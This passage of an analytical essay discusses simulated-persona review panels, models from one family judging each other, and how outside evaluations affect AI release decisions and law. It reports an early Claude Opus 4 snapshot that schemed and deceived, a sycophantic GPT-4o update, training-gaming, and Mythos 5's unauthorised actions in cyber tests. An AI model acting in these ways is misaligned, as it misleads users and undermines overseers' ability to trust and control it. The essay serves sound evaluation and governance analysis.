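If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the variance is σ²/*n*, as in an ordinary survey. If they are correlated, the panel is only as accurate as a smaller panel with independent errors. The size of that smaller panel is the effective size:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

A panel of 100 members with a correlation *r* of 0.3 has an effective size of 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Adding more members hardly helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/*r*.

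| Correlation between errors | Effective size of 10 members | Of 100 members | Of 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The 0.3 is an illustration, and the real figure will depend on the model, the personas and the questions. A company can estimate it using pilot questions that real parents have also answered, by subtracting the parents' average from each simulated answer and checking whether the members' errors rise and fall together across questions.

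Correlated errors are dangerous partly because the panel's own answers do not reveal them. Suppose the simulated parents rate their concern from 1 to 7 and each is typically off by one point. If the errors were independent, the average of 100 answers would typically be off by 0.1. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors, it would be off by about 0.55. But calculating the uncertainty from the spread of answers would give about 0.08, because errors that all the members share do not add to the spread.

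Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the loss can be large in practice. Their studies had about 700 participants on average, each with a digital twin, and the twins' average answer typically differed from the participants' average by 0.35 standard deviations. They calculate that this is about as accurate as the average answer of ten real people. The table counts simulated people with independent errors, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

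Using models from several developers or basing each persona on a different real person may reduce the correlation, but running the same prompt more times does not.

### When a model reviews its own family

A developer will probably run the panel on one of its own language models, partly to keep the unreleased product secret. The simulated reviewers will have much the same training as the model under review and may share its blind spots. If the tutor mistakes a complete answer for a helpful hint, a parent simulated by a related model may make the same mistake.

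Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows how much of a developer's testing can depend on related models. The previous version, Opus 4.7, summarised training transcripts so that Anthropic could look for worrying behaviour. It also scored how well Opus 4.8 followed the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards investigated Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 automated sessions.

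Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7's judgments might reflect its own biases. It tested whether the model gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, and concluded that this favouritism did not greatly affect the scores. But the test can't detect mistakes that Opus 4.7 shares with the model it is judging. If both apply the same wrong standard of honesty, Opus 4.7 will approve of bad answers that meet that standard. Agreement between the two models is therefore better evidence that they are consistent with each other than that either is right. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8, which reduced the dependence on Anthropic's own models, but they covered fewer scenarios.

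A related model can still be a useful critic. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the card and access to internal discussions, as it later did when Mythos 5 reviewed the Fable 5.1 card. Mythos Preview described the draft as mostly accurate but pointed out that none of the evaluations tested for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well during training to influence how training changes it. A person can check whether a test is missing, so it hardly matters which model pointed it out, but the judgment that the rest of the draft was accurate is much harder to check.

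A developer could instead run another company's open-weight model on its own computers, which would keep the product secret. But different companies train their models on much of the same text, so some errors would probably still overlap.

### What to check before relying on a panel

Before the company announces that most parents approve of the tutor, or takes a lack of objections as a sign of safety, it should ask:

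- Whom does the panel represent? "Parents" is too vague if the tutor is for eight-year-olds who are learning English. Batzner and colleagues recommend defining the task and the population first, then basing the personas on real data.
- Does detailed information about people improve the predictions? The company should compare the panel with a model that knows nothing about the individuals, and with a simple guess that everyone gives the most common answer.
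- Which groups does it get wrong? A good overall score can hide poor results for a small group, so the company needs enough real people from each group to score it separately.
- Does it notice a serious fault? The company could show the panel a version of the tutor with a problem that real parents have already spotted. If the simulated parents still approve, their approval of the finished product means little.
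- Do the answers survive a change of model or wording? If a small edit to the prompt turns 80% approval into 50%, neither figure is a finding about parents.
- Would it have predicted complaints about an earlier product? The company should choose one released after the model's training data ends, because otherwise the model may simply remember what users said.

The company should decide what counts as passing before it sees the results, and it should report every run. Otherwise it could keep adjusting the personas until they approved of the tutor.

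Most of these checks require real parents. Once the company has recruited 50 of them to validate its simulation, it may learn more by asking them about the tutor directly, because hundreds of digital twins were only about as accurate as ten people.

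## Whether a review can change the release decision

At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives decide whether to release a model, and neither company's safety framework gives an outside reviewer the power to block a release.

### Who receives a finding and who decides

Anthropic staff draft a risk report, collect criticism from colleagues and usually ask trusted outsiders for comments. The report and feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's safety policy. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026, these two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

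The board and the Trust therefore normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. But both bodies must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other companies are already creating.

Formal external review starts even later. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the executives may already have made the decision. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. For now, outsiders have a better chance of affecting a release by commenting informally on a draft or testing the model before launch.

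Anthropic also decides whether formal review is compulsory. A significantly redacted report requires it only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. METR's finding that some models had plausibly done so does not trigger the requirement. A change that Anthropic (2026) made in April also lets the Trust request an external review, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers.

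Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, would have given a critical reviewer stronger grounds for objecting to a release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A reviewer who showed that the protections were inadequate could have cited that promise.

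Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But it expects to often lack the information to tell whether such a condition applies.

At OpenAI, findings go first to the Safety Advisory Group, which the company describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews standard test results before a release. It can ask for deeper investigation, including tests by outsiders, and it judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. The group tries to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive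 as possible" while reducing the risk, so it is more likely to propose an extra filter than a long delay.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a firmer rule that if a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy it until the company has reduced that risk sufficiently. OpenAI still judges what is acceptable, but it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. That precedent helps outside reviewers, who may not be able to prove that a model can help make a weapon but can often show that the company's tests fail to rule that out.

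### What "as appropriate" commits a company to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say they use outside evaluations, but each leaves itself room not to. Charnock and colleagues collected the wording.

| Company | Commitment to outside evaluation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluations conducted "internally and by external parties as appropriate" |
| OpenAI | Work with third parties "when available and feasible" |
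| Google DeepMind | Include "external evaluations" in risk assessments "as appropriate" |

OpenAI's commitment has a further condition. It applies only if the company decides that a release warrants deeper testing.

Some flexibility is reasonable, because a minor update may not need weeks of outside testing and there may be no qualified evaluator available for some risks. But an outsider could hardly ever show that a company had broken a commitment this flexible. If Google DeepMind released a model that no outsider had tested, it would only have to say that outside testing had not been appropriate.

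A company could keep its flexibility and still make a promise that outsiders can check. For example, it could commit to outside testing for every model that does substantially better than its predecessor on a named set of tests, and publish its reasons whenever it makes an exception. Readers could then see how often it made exceptions and judge whether the reasons were good.

Companies could also say what they did with reviewers' advice. Anthropic's policy calls for external reviewers to publish their disagreements and recommendations, but does not require the company to publish a reply. OpenAI replied in detail to the advice it received on gpt-oss.

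### What OpenAI did with the advice on gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to review its methods. According to METR (2025), OpenAI limited the reviewers to recommending additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model's weights.

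METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. It later counted how many OpenAI had implemented.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Requests for other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

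OpenAI counted nine. The difference may come from a request that METR considered only partly met. METR had labelled six of its recommendations highly urgent, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five and partly addressed the sixth.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled highly urgent. These totals do not quite match METR's, because subtracting METR's share leaves the other reviewers with five recommendations but six highly urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged or relabelled some of them.

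Some of the advice that OpenAI took could have affected the result. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so whether a new model was classified as highly dangerous might depend on that test. An earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance, and OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added deliberately flawed laboratory procedures to the dangerous version's training to prepare it better for the test.

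OpenAI only partly met one of METR's requests, which was for clear criteria for classifying a model as highly dangerous. OpenAI first replied that it used "a holistic process" that considers test results, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company stuck to them once it had seen the results.

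OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the deliberately dangerous version did not reach the company's "High" level in biology or hacking, and OpenAI released the model. The outside advice clearly improved the evidence for this decision. But the counts are weak evidence on whether outsiders could have changed the decision, because OpenAI had limited them to improvements it could make in under three weeks and had not asked whether it should release the model.

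Another outside finding was more relevant to the release decision. OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of models that anyone can download. SecureBio found that the dangerous, retrained version of gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest such model available when SecureBio began its evaluation. The comparison was uneven because nobody had retrained the DeepSeek model in the same way, but the finding still might have counted against release.

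While the review was under way, two Chinese companies released the models Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI tested them, found them competitive with the dangerous version of gpt-oss, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what was already available. This argument is reasonable for one release, but if every developer uses the last release to justify the next, the risk may keep rising even though no single release seems to add much. OpenAI also made the deciding comparison itself, after the outside assessment. It could not undo the decision, because it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

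### When testers have doubts but the numbers look good

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and the company withdrew the update within days. In an account published that May, OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, the formal tests looked good, and users who tried the update in a small experiment seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy that could have backed up the testers' impression. It released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

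These testers worked for OpenAI, so the case does not show how the company treats outsiders. If anything it is more worrying, because the testers had access to the model and gave their warning before the launch, yet OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers. OpenAI later promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when it could not measure them precisely.

An outside reviewer with a similar doubt would probably do better to test it. If a reviewer suspects that a model is too agreeable, they could write 50 conversations in which a user proposes something harmful, such as stopping a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor, and count how often the model approves. The same goes for an objection from a simulated parent. A company can easily dismiss "parents may not like this", but will find it harder to dismiss evidence that its tutor gave away the answer in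 30 of 50 homework sessions.

### Releases that changed after an outside review

The clearest case of an outside reviewer advising against release came in May 2025. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card and attributed the behaviour largely to the snapshot being too willing to follow harmful instructions. It released a later version in which it believed this fault was mostly fixed.

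Customers therefore received a different version from the one Apollo had warned about. It is hard to say how much the warning contributed to the change, because Anthropic was still training the model and might have fixed the fault anyway. Anthropic could also follow the advice without giving up its product, because the advice concerned a snapshot that it could replace.

Outside tests have also led companies to repair safeguards. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (carvao, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found vulnerabilities while working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the companies later patched them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that UK government testers tried to get around early versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and that their findings informed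 changes to the company's defences.

In two cases from 2026, developers restricted who could use a finished model after the US government became involved. Ticong reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a government review. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request. These restrictions cost the companies more than a patch would have, because paying customers had to wait for access.

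But it is unclear whether a test result caused either restriction. The government may have found something alarming, or it may have wanted American organisations to have the models first whatever the tests showed. Private evaluators such as METR publish much of their reasoning but can't make a company delay a release. The government seems able to, but the public has seen much less of its reasoning.

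### How strong a warning has to be

Reviewers make mistakes, so even a company that takes outside reviews seriously will sometimes be right to release a model despite a warning. A simple calculation shows when a review should change the decision.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model has a serious flaw. Suppose also that an outside review would detect such a flaw 40% of the time and raise a false alarm about 10% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would have the flaw. The review would flag 20 of the flawed models (40% of 50) and 95 of the sound ones (10% of 950).

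After a warning, the chance of a flaw is therefore 20 out of 115, or 17.4%. After a clean review, 30 flawed models remain among 885, so the chance is 3.4%. The same calculation as a formula, for a warning, is

P(flaw | warning) = (0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.174.

Suppose the developer will delay a release only if the chance of a flaw is above some threshold. If the threshold is 10%, the developer will release the model after a clean review and delay it after a warning. If the threshold is 25%, the developer will release the model either way, and if it is 2%, the developer will delay either way. The review can change the decision only if the threshold is between 3.4% and 17.4%.

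Better reviews widen that range, as the following table shows. All three rows start from a 5% chance of a flaw.

| Flaws detected | False alarms | Chance of a flaw after a clean review | Chance of a flaw after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| 80% | 10% | 1.2% | 29.6% |
| 40% | 2% | 3.1% | 51.3% |

Doubling the detection rate makes a clean review more reassuring, but cutting false alarms does much more to make a warning credible. Most models in this example are sound, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more wrong warnings than right ones. An evaluator that wants a developer to act on bad news should therefore use some of its limited time to confirm the problem. For example, repeating a worrying result on the final checkpoint would answer the objection that the fault belonged to an earlier version.

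If a delay would let the developer fix the flaw completely, delaying is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw is greater than the cost of the delay divided by the harm the flaw would do. Suppose the harm would be $1 billion and the delay would cost $250 million. The threshold for delaying is then 25%, so a 17.4% chance is not enough. But if an extra filter would also prevent the harm and would cost only $100 million, the threshold for adding it is 10%, and the same warning would justify it.

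This may help explain why outside findings have led to patches more often than to postponed launches. This pattern does not necessarily mean that companies ignore their reviewers.

The calculation also shows how a company can make a decision that is sensible for itself but bad for everyone else. Suppose that a delay would cost $100 million and the flaw would do $1 billion of harm, half of it to people who cannot make the company pay. Counting all the harm, the threshold is 10%, and the company should delay after a warning. If the company counts only the $500 million it would bear, its threshold is 20% and it will release the model. A more persuasive review could prevent this, as could a law that made the company bear more of the cost or gave the decision to someone else.

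Real developers do not know these figures precisely. A reviewer's detection rate is especially hard to estimate, since nobody knows how many flaws the reviewer has missed. Before a review, developers could still write down what result would make them delay the release. If they can't think of one, the review may improve their safeguards or inform the public, but it will not affect the release date.

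### What the law requires

A law could require a developer to disclose what it has done, have an outsider check it, or get permission before release. The main American and European rules on frontier AI mostly require disclosure and are beginning to require outside checks.

| Rule | Disclosure | Outside check | Government approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Required | Not required | Not required |
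| Illinois's SB 315 | Required | Annual audit of compliance with the law's requirements | Not required |
| EU code of practice | Required of companies that sign | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Not required |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No public disclosure of the classified tests | Government testing of participating companies' models | Not required |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets companies design their own methods of managing risk but requires them to disclose those methods. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the state took this approach because companies have much of the technical expertise and AI changes so fast that detailed rules might soon be out of date. The state therefore collects evidence and gives public bodies ways to check what companies claim. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

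When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to report how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer can comply by reporting that none were. That might embarrass the company but would not stop the release. The law also focuses on catastrophic risks, so it would not require a company to report that parents had objected to a homework tutor.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's requirements for their safety frameworks. The law gives an outsider a role that does not depend on the developer's goodwill, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

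An annual compliance audit is also very different from a review of each model. A developer might release several models between audits. If the developer's framework promises outside testing only "as appropriate", the auditor may have little to check beyond whether the developer made that judgment.

The EU code comes closest to requiring outsiders to test a model itself. It is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty in their own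 assessment.

Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, but they could cover many releases, because developers often describe a new model as an improvement on the last one and there are few qualified evaluators. A company also decides for itself, at least at first, whether an exception applies.

The code does not require the evaluator's approval for release. A company could receive a critical report, explain why it disagrees and release the model anyway. Separately, the European Commission can ask a company under the AI Act to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company that refuses. An outside finding could give the Commission grounds to make such a request, but probably only once the model was on the market.

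China comes closer to requiring permission. Since 2023, it has required companies to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms if they offer the public generative AI that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Carvao notes that these rules are closely tied to censorship and state control of information. That is one reason to be careful about copying them, since a government that can block dangerous models may also be able to block models whose output is critical of it.

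### Who gets to test first

The US government has become more involved in pre-release testing without requiring companies to obtain a licence. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Executive Order 14409 followed in June. It directs a small group of national security officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), if a model scores above a classified threshold, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to the model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The general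 public would get access after those partners.

The arrangement is voluntary, but a developer might not want to risk offending a government that buys its products and could regulate it more strictly by declining. A request from the White House to test a model first can therefore have much more effect than a recommendation from METR, although neither is legally binding. Thirty days is also longer than most private evaluators have had with an unreleased model.

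The Federation of American Scientists objects to the concentration of power in this system. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Because the tests are classified, outside experts can't point out mistakes. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres assess the tests and that the government publish criteria for choosing partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

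That would add a check without publishing details useful to attackers. It would also add time, which some critics of government testing fear most. Carvao quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who warned that innovation could "move at the speed of Washington". Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, said reviews should take a few days or a few weeks. Carvao favours a law that would limit testing to a narrow class of models, set deadlines and protect trade secrets. Such a law could also say what happens when a model does badly, which a voluntary agreement can leave to negotiation.

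Other governments have less influence over American developers. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. According to Ticong's summary of that report, the decision caused concern inside the institute and the British government. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. Neither side disclosed whether the institute would get the model later.

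Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute because it was offering the model only to selected US organisations, but it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let the institute test it. It may also have been responding to the institute's recent tests, run with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, which recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls. It has not confirmed that this was why it withheld the newer model, and there is no public evidence that the White House asked it to withhold it.

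If the pause was the reason, then uncovering some of the most serious misbehaviour anyone had reported in a Claude model would have led to less outside testing of the next one. Anthropic could reasonably want to prevent another test from affecting real people's software. But the institute could have run many useful tests without internet access, and any fault it found before the launch would have been easier to fix.

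The public also had a stake in the result, because Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share weights, and a fault in them could affect users of both. The US government may have tested the model thoroughly, but if the tests were classified, British officials would have to take the result on trust unless the US government chose to share it.
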